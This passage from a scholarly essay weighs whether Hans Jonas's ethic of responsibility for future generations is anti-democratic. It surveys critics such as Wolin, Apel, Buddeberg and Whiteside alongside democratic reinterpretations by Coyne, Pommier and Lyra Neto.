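In 1991 Jonas still supported the constitutional idea. He told Greisch and colleagues that the protection of nature belonged in the constitutions of responsible democracies, with the same standing as basic human rights, so that short-term decisions could not override it. But he rejected treating nature as a legal person that could make a contract with mankind, because nature has no obligations towards us.

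Jonas's interviewers mentioned that the German government was already planning an amendment on the environment. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the foreign minister, told Jonas that he had often cited him in speeches. Jonas had also seen a newspaper report of a parliamentary debate in which Christian and Social Democrats quoted him against each other. Chacón Aguirre writes that the 1994 clause on future generations came about "echoing Jonas", which describes a resemblance. It is plausible that Jonas helped build support for such a clause, but the fact that politicians cited him does not show that they took it from him.

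The clause also differs from his 1987 proposals. It commits the state to protecting the natural foundations of life for future generations, but it prescribes no moratoria or qualified majorities and does not ban new technologies pending parliament's approval. The Federal Constitutional Court's 2021 climate ruling came closer to the problem he had left unsolved, because greenhouse gas emissions are already causing harm. The judges objected that the law lacked sufficient rules for cutting emissions after 2030 and so left later generations to face drastic restrictions on their freedom. Jonas had likewise told his audience in 1987 that people who refuse to limit themselves put their freedom at risk. The judges held an elected parliament to that principle without suspending anyone's vote, although parliament still had to decide what people would give up.

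## Was Jonas an opponent of democracy?

Several of Jonas's critics read the political chapters of his 1979 book as an attack on democracy. According to Jonas's memoirs, as recounted in Lyra Neto's *Viver é melhor que sonhar* ("Living Is Better than Dreaming", 2020), Karl Popper, who wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, accused him of defending fascist and dictatorial positions. The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel also thought him anti-democratic. Richard Wolin, an American intellectual historian, made the broadest charge, that Jonas's thought as a whole is deeply reactionary.

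### The charge that Jonas was reactionary

Wolin made his case in *Heidegger's Children* (2001), a book about Jonas, Hannah Arendt, Karl Löwith and Herbert Marcuse. All four were Jewish students of Martin Heidegger, the philosopher who joined the Nazi party in 1933. Wolin thought they had never fully given up their teacher's distrust of democracy. Dinneen reports that Wolin pointed to Jonas's suggestion that people might need a benign tyrant to make them respect the limits of nature.

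Coyne (2018), in *A Defence of Hans Jonas’ Critique of Modernity and Ethic of Responsibility*, agrees that Jonas's 1979 political theory is "largely unpalatable". But he considers Wolin's wholesale charge misguided, because he thinks most of Jonas's philosophy is still valuable and does not depend on the tyrant.

Some of that philosophy does look backwards. According to Coyne, Jonas blamed nihilism, the ecological crisis and the dangers of biotechnology on the turn against Aristotle in sixteenth-century thought. But Jonas did not want to restore Aristotle's science or his society. He accepted evolution, and reasoned that if human minds developed gradually out of simpler forms of life, something like purpose must already exist in simple organisms, which have to keep exchanging matter with their surroundings to stay alive. People can accept or reject this argument without taking any view on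 who should govern.

Heidegger's influence is also weak evidence against Jonas. Jonas's early work dealt with the Gnostics, ancient religious groups who felt like strangers in a hostile world, and Nielsen-Sikora and Gordon describe his criticism of them as partly aimed at Heidegger. Still, Jonas had compared the statesman with a parent, who needs nobody's consent, before he raised the idea of a benevolent tyrant, so that idea was not an isolated lapse. Anyone who wants to keep his ethics and drop his politics has to revise the comparison too.

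Lyra Neto suggests that Jonas's distrust of voters came instead from Hitler's rise to power with popular support. This is a plausible account of Jonas's thinking, but the history also supports the opposite lesson. The Nazis never won a majority in a free national election, and a small circle of conservative politicians made Hitler chancellor because they expected to control him. Buddeberg points to the end of the dictatorship. The Allies could defeat Germany only by military force and in alliance with Stalin, which may have made it easier to believe that an extreme danger calls for extreme means. But that alliance did not require Britain or the United States to become dictatorships.

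### Who would appoint the elite, and who would remove it?

Jonas thought only an elite could take responsibility for the distant future. Buddeberg objects to this elite in her essay in the collection by Nielsen-Sikora and Gordon, asking who would authorise it, how it could know enough, what would keep it from serving itself, and who would end its rule.

Knowing more than others doesn't give anyone the authority to rule. A surgeon may know better than his patient that an operation is necessary, but he still needs the patient's permission. An election would give the elite authority, but the elite would then depend on the voters whom Jonas wanted to bypass.

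Buddeberg challenges Jonas on the question of knowledge by quoting his own writing on eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity. Jonas asked who should decide which forms of eugenics were legitimate, and on the basis of what knowledge. He answered that anyone who claimed to have such knowledge should be disqualified for claiming it.

An ecological ruler would have to act on views about how people should live. To cut consumption by a third, the ruler must decide whether to ration meat or close steelworks, how many jobs to sacrifice, and how much risk to leave for later. A defender of Jonas could reply that the ruler, unlike the eugenicist, does not need to know what human beings ought to become, only what would destroy them. But that knowledge would not settle these decisions, and Jonas gave no reason to trust someone who claims to know the answers more than he trusted the eugenicist.

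Jonas answered the question of motive by assuming that the tyrant means well. Yet he had described communist officials who took extra for themselves, and a government that is allowed to deceive the public can also hide its own corruption.

Jonas gave no procedure for ending the elite's rule and relied on hope instead. In the essay in which he accepted a pause of freedom, he argued that the capacity for freedom is inseparable from human nature, so a tyrant can banish it from public life for a time but cannot extinguish it. He added that here, for once, hope takes precedence over fear. The exception is odd because a forecast of permanent dictatorship is exactly the kind of bad forecast that people should take seriously under his heuristics of fear. Jonas did not explain why the method should apply to new technologies but not to new rulers.

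Buddeberg concludes that the proposal can only be a dramatic warning, and that even as a warning it gives people little idea of what to do.

### Expertise and coercion

Political theorist Kerry Whiteside, who objected to Jonas's comparison of systems, thinks Jonas's authoritarianism begins with his reliance on science. In *Precautionary Politics* (2006), which Dinneen quotes, Whiteside argues that most people find the natural sciences hard to understand and are unwilling to limit themselves. If only ecologists can identify nature's limits, and the public will neither follow their reasoning nor act on it, then Jonas's premises lead to rule by those who understand the science.

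The difficulty of the science does not by itself require handing power to scientists. Few voters could follow the chemistry of the ozone layer, but in 1987 elected governments relied on scientists' advice and agreed in the Montreal Protocol to restrict the chemicals that were destroying it. Ordinary consumers had to give up little, however, because industry could develop substitutes, so the agreement does not show that voters would accept the sacrifices Jonas had in mind. Whiteside's argument, like Jonas's, depends mainly on the claim that the public is unwilling to make such sacrifices.

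Jonas also had less confidence in experts than the argument requires. Dinneen points out that Jonas thought a science of the global environment would have to combine the work of biologists, chemists, economists, city planners and many others, and doubted that anyone could ever compute the result. Experts who cannot yet agree on a forecast would struggle to govern by it. Whiteside (2020), in *Retour à Jonas* ("Back to Jonas"), calls Jonas's politics debatable but warns that people who ignore him may underestimate how hard it is to meet duties to future generations.

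According to Dinneen, Marianna Gensabella Furnari calls the noble lie a "self-contradictory solution" because it uses coercion to impose a responsibility that ought to arise from freedom. For example, if a government secretly cuts the supply of petrol, drivers will burn less of it, but not because they have taken responsibility.

Jonas could reply that the climate benefits whatever the driver's motives, and that democracies use compulsion too. This is a fair defence of compulsion by law, because someone who obeys a rationing law knows what it requires and why, and can come to agree with it. The reply does not justify the lie, since nobody can take responsibility for a danger the government has concealed from him. So Furnari's objection counts more heavily against deception than against force.

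### Apel's shared responsibility

Like Jonas, Apel thought that technology had brought mankind into a crisis, through nuclear weapons as well as ecological damage, and that people had to organise their responsibility on a planetary scale. But he assigned this responsibility to everyone who can take part in an argument. His discourse ethics, developed alongside Jürgen Habermas, justifies norms by free argument among all those affected. Apel held that anyone who argues seriously has already accepted the basic rules of argument, including a share of responsibility for solving common problems. He called this share "primordial" because people have it before they hold any job or office.

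Suppose fertiliser from two hundred farms is poisoning a lake. No single farmer caused the damage, and none can stop it alone. On Apel's view, the farmers, the anglers and the families who drink the water are all responsible for raising the problem publicly, discussing it and creating an institution to deal with it. They might appoint an inspector, who then becomes personally responsible for testing the water. If he ignores bad results, they have to replace him or reform his office. Jonas's elite has no superiors who could do this. Apel also avoids the difficulty that mankind is not an agent, because his theory only requires many people to coordinate their actions.

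Buddeberg, who finds Apel's approach more promising than Jonas's, describes several other differences between them. Apel doubted that people can feel the remote effects of what millions of them do together, and thought many feel powerless, so he wanted people to rely on reason instead of feeling. But people who accept an argument for restraint may still not act on it, a problem Jonas had tried to solve.

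Apel also rejected what he saw as Jonas's opposition between responsibility and progress. He argued that people have altered nature so much that they can no longer preserve it without new technology. If cleaner technology can replace part of the sacrifice Jonas thought necessary, politicians can ask less of voters, which weakens the case for bypassing democracy.

Apel objected that the parental model makes responsibility run in only one direction. Buddeberg thinks the difference between Apel and Jonas here is small, because Jonas allowed that the roles can be reversed, and children do grow up. This holds for families and generations, but the subjects of a tyranny never get their turn to govern.

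Robert Spaemann, who gave the address in Jonas's honour in 1987, objected to discourse ethics on the grounds that agreement does not make a claim true. If everyone around a polluted lake agreed that the water was safe, it would still poison them. The people who will live there in two hundred years also cannot join the discussion. Apel required participants to consider the interests of everyone affected, but in practice the living would have to decide what those interests are, and they have a motive to misjudge them.

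Spaemann's points show that discussion has limits, but they are not an argument for an elite, which is subject to the same limits.

### What a free society should not tolerate

In *The Limits of Tolerance and Responsibility*, Kolednjak (2025) uses Jonas to limit what people may permit one another. Voltaire defended tolerance because everyone makes mistakes. John Stuart Mill would restrict freedom only to prevent harm to others, and Popper would deny tolerance to movements that aim to abolish it. Kolednjak argues that all three were thinking of people alive at the same time, and of damage that could usually be repaired. She therefore would not tolerate actions that violate Jonas's imperative, and she treats uncertainty, Voltaire's reason for tolerating more, as a reason for restraint.

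This limit could bind a parliament as well as a dictator. Kolednjak calls its foundation "non-political" because the limit rests on the value and vulnerability of life, not on any constitution. But someone still has to decide when an action has crossed it, and the dispute about Jonas is largely about who should decide.

Limiting actions also differs from limiting opinions. A government that closes a dangerous chemical plant restrains an action. If it also bans a newspaper that disputes the danger, it loses a means of finding out that it was wrong. Voltaire's point about human error therefore still holds for debate, even if Jonas was right about technology. Popper's rule would also apply to a would-be ecological dictator who planned to abolish debate.

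### Was the talk of tyranny a warning?

Jonas said in 1987 that he had meant to warn of tyranny, and Dinneen's reading of the book would support him. Dinneen argues that the passages on tyranny and the noble lie are themselves exercises in the heuristics of fear, in which Jonas imagined a form of government that his readers would hate so that they would cut their consumption before anyone could force them to. Dinneen compares this with Jonas's use of *Brave New World*. The philosopher Sganzerla, whom Lyra Neto quotes, also thinks Jonas wanted to caution people that continued exploitation of nature might one day oblige them to adopt despotic measures.

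The passages that support Jonas's own explanation, such as the one expressing his hope for the grim truth, also support Dinneen's reading. Jonas also recommended imagining catastrophes, so he had probably thought of a political one.

Other passages are harder to read as warnings. Huxley made his readers recoil by showing them daily life in his engineered society, but Jonas described no secret police, prisons or frightened citizens. He listed the advantages of autocracy and gave his tyrant good intentions and correct insights, which are unlikely to frighten readers. Dinneen himself sees "a modest utopian hope" in the description and asks whether such a tyranny has ever existed. Jonas's remark that equality must at least appear to exist reads more like advice to rulers than a threat to their subjects. He also stated as his own view that only an elite could take on responsibility for the future.

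Dinneen also relies on an endnote about one of Jonas's axioms, that it is better for beings to have purposes than to have none. In it, Jonas admitted that his argument for the axiom exploits a preference his readers already have. Dinneen takes this as a hint that Jonas shaped his arguments for their political effect. If he did, his readers have less reason to take any of his statements about tyranny at face value, including his later claim that he had only been warning them.

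Even if Dinneen is right about its purpose, a warning that people must act now or a tyrant will have to save them works only on readers who believe that a tyrant could. Someone who thinks dictators are usually incompetent or corrupt would expect to get both the tyranny and the ecological disaster. Dinneen's interpretation can thus show that Jonas didn't want a tyranny, but Jonas still believed that one might work, which is the central claim of eco-authoritarianism.

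Coyne thinks Dinneen's reading is probably too generous. He would rather concede that Jonas's political theory of 1979 went wrong and correct it using Jonas's later writings.

### Democratic versions of Jonas

Coyne finds moments in the later work where Jonas was moving towards a republican conception of citizenship and the state, and he calls this emerging view ecological republicanism. Republicans in this sense think citizens maintain their freedom together by taking part in public life and accepting duties. A republican can agree with Jonas that liberals neglect duties and still expect citizens to impose those duties on themselves. Jonas's 1987 speech, which placed the new duty on every citizen, is good evidence for Coyne's interpretation.

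However, Jonas's position was not fully republican. Many republicans hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. They would therefore reject a benevolent tyranny even if the tyrant never did anything wrong. Jonas never made this objection, and he accepted a pause in freedom where a strict republican would at least have insisted on controls. Coyne also has to build a political theory from Jonas's scattered remarks, which contain little about how citizens would reach decisions or settle disagreements.

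Coyne argues that Jonas failed to show that his imperative is objectively valid. Coyne instead defends it as an account of the virtues people should have, on grounds he describes as relativistic. If Coyne is right, no ruler can claim to be enforcing a proven moral truth, and anyone who wants a society to live by the imperative has to persuade other people to adopt it.

In *The Problem of Environmental Democracy* (2019), Éric Pommier argues that Jonas's principle can guide the development of political institutions for environmental purposes, and he uses it to support a deliberative conception of them. He later wrote a book on the subject, *La democracia medioambiental* (2022). In a deliberative democracy, citizens or their representatives must give each other reasons before they decide, instead of just counting their initial preferences. Jonas's imperative could require them to explain how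 each proposal would affect future generations.

This combination would repair a weakness in each theory. Apel's theory sets out how people should argue but does not guarantee that anyone will raise the interests of the unborn, whereas Jonas raised those interests without explaining how free citizens should decide. Even the combination would not ensure the right outcome, because people can hear the arguments for protecting future generations and still vote for short-term benefits such as cheaper petrol.

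Lyra Neto objects that Jonas rejected democracy after considering only its representative form. Lyra Neto proposes the direct democracy of Murray Bookchin (1921–2006), an American thinker who wanted citizens to govern their towns through open assemblies, as in ancient Athens but without the Athenian exclusion of women, slaves and foreigners. Bookchin thought environmental destruction and social domination had common roots, so he did not expect a more powerful state to cure either. Lyra Neto adds that the centralised bureaucracy Jonas relied on is a product of the modern technology Jonas wanted to restrain. Lyra Neto also fears that a benevolent tyranny would turn into a "green autocracy", which he finds as terrifying as ecological catastrophe.

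Assemblies might well make sacrifices easier to accept. People who help work out a rationing plan have less reason to suspect that it favours the privileged, and Jonas thought this suspicion could wreck a policy of restraint. But he distrusted voters because they put present interests first, and citizens can do that in an assembly too. A town might also vote to keep a profitable power station whose smoke drifts over neighbouring towns. Bookchin's proposal would let more living people take part in decisions, but the unborn would still depend on participants choosing to speak for them.
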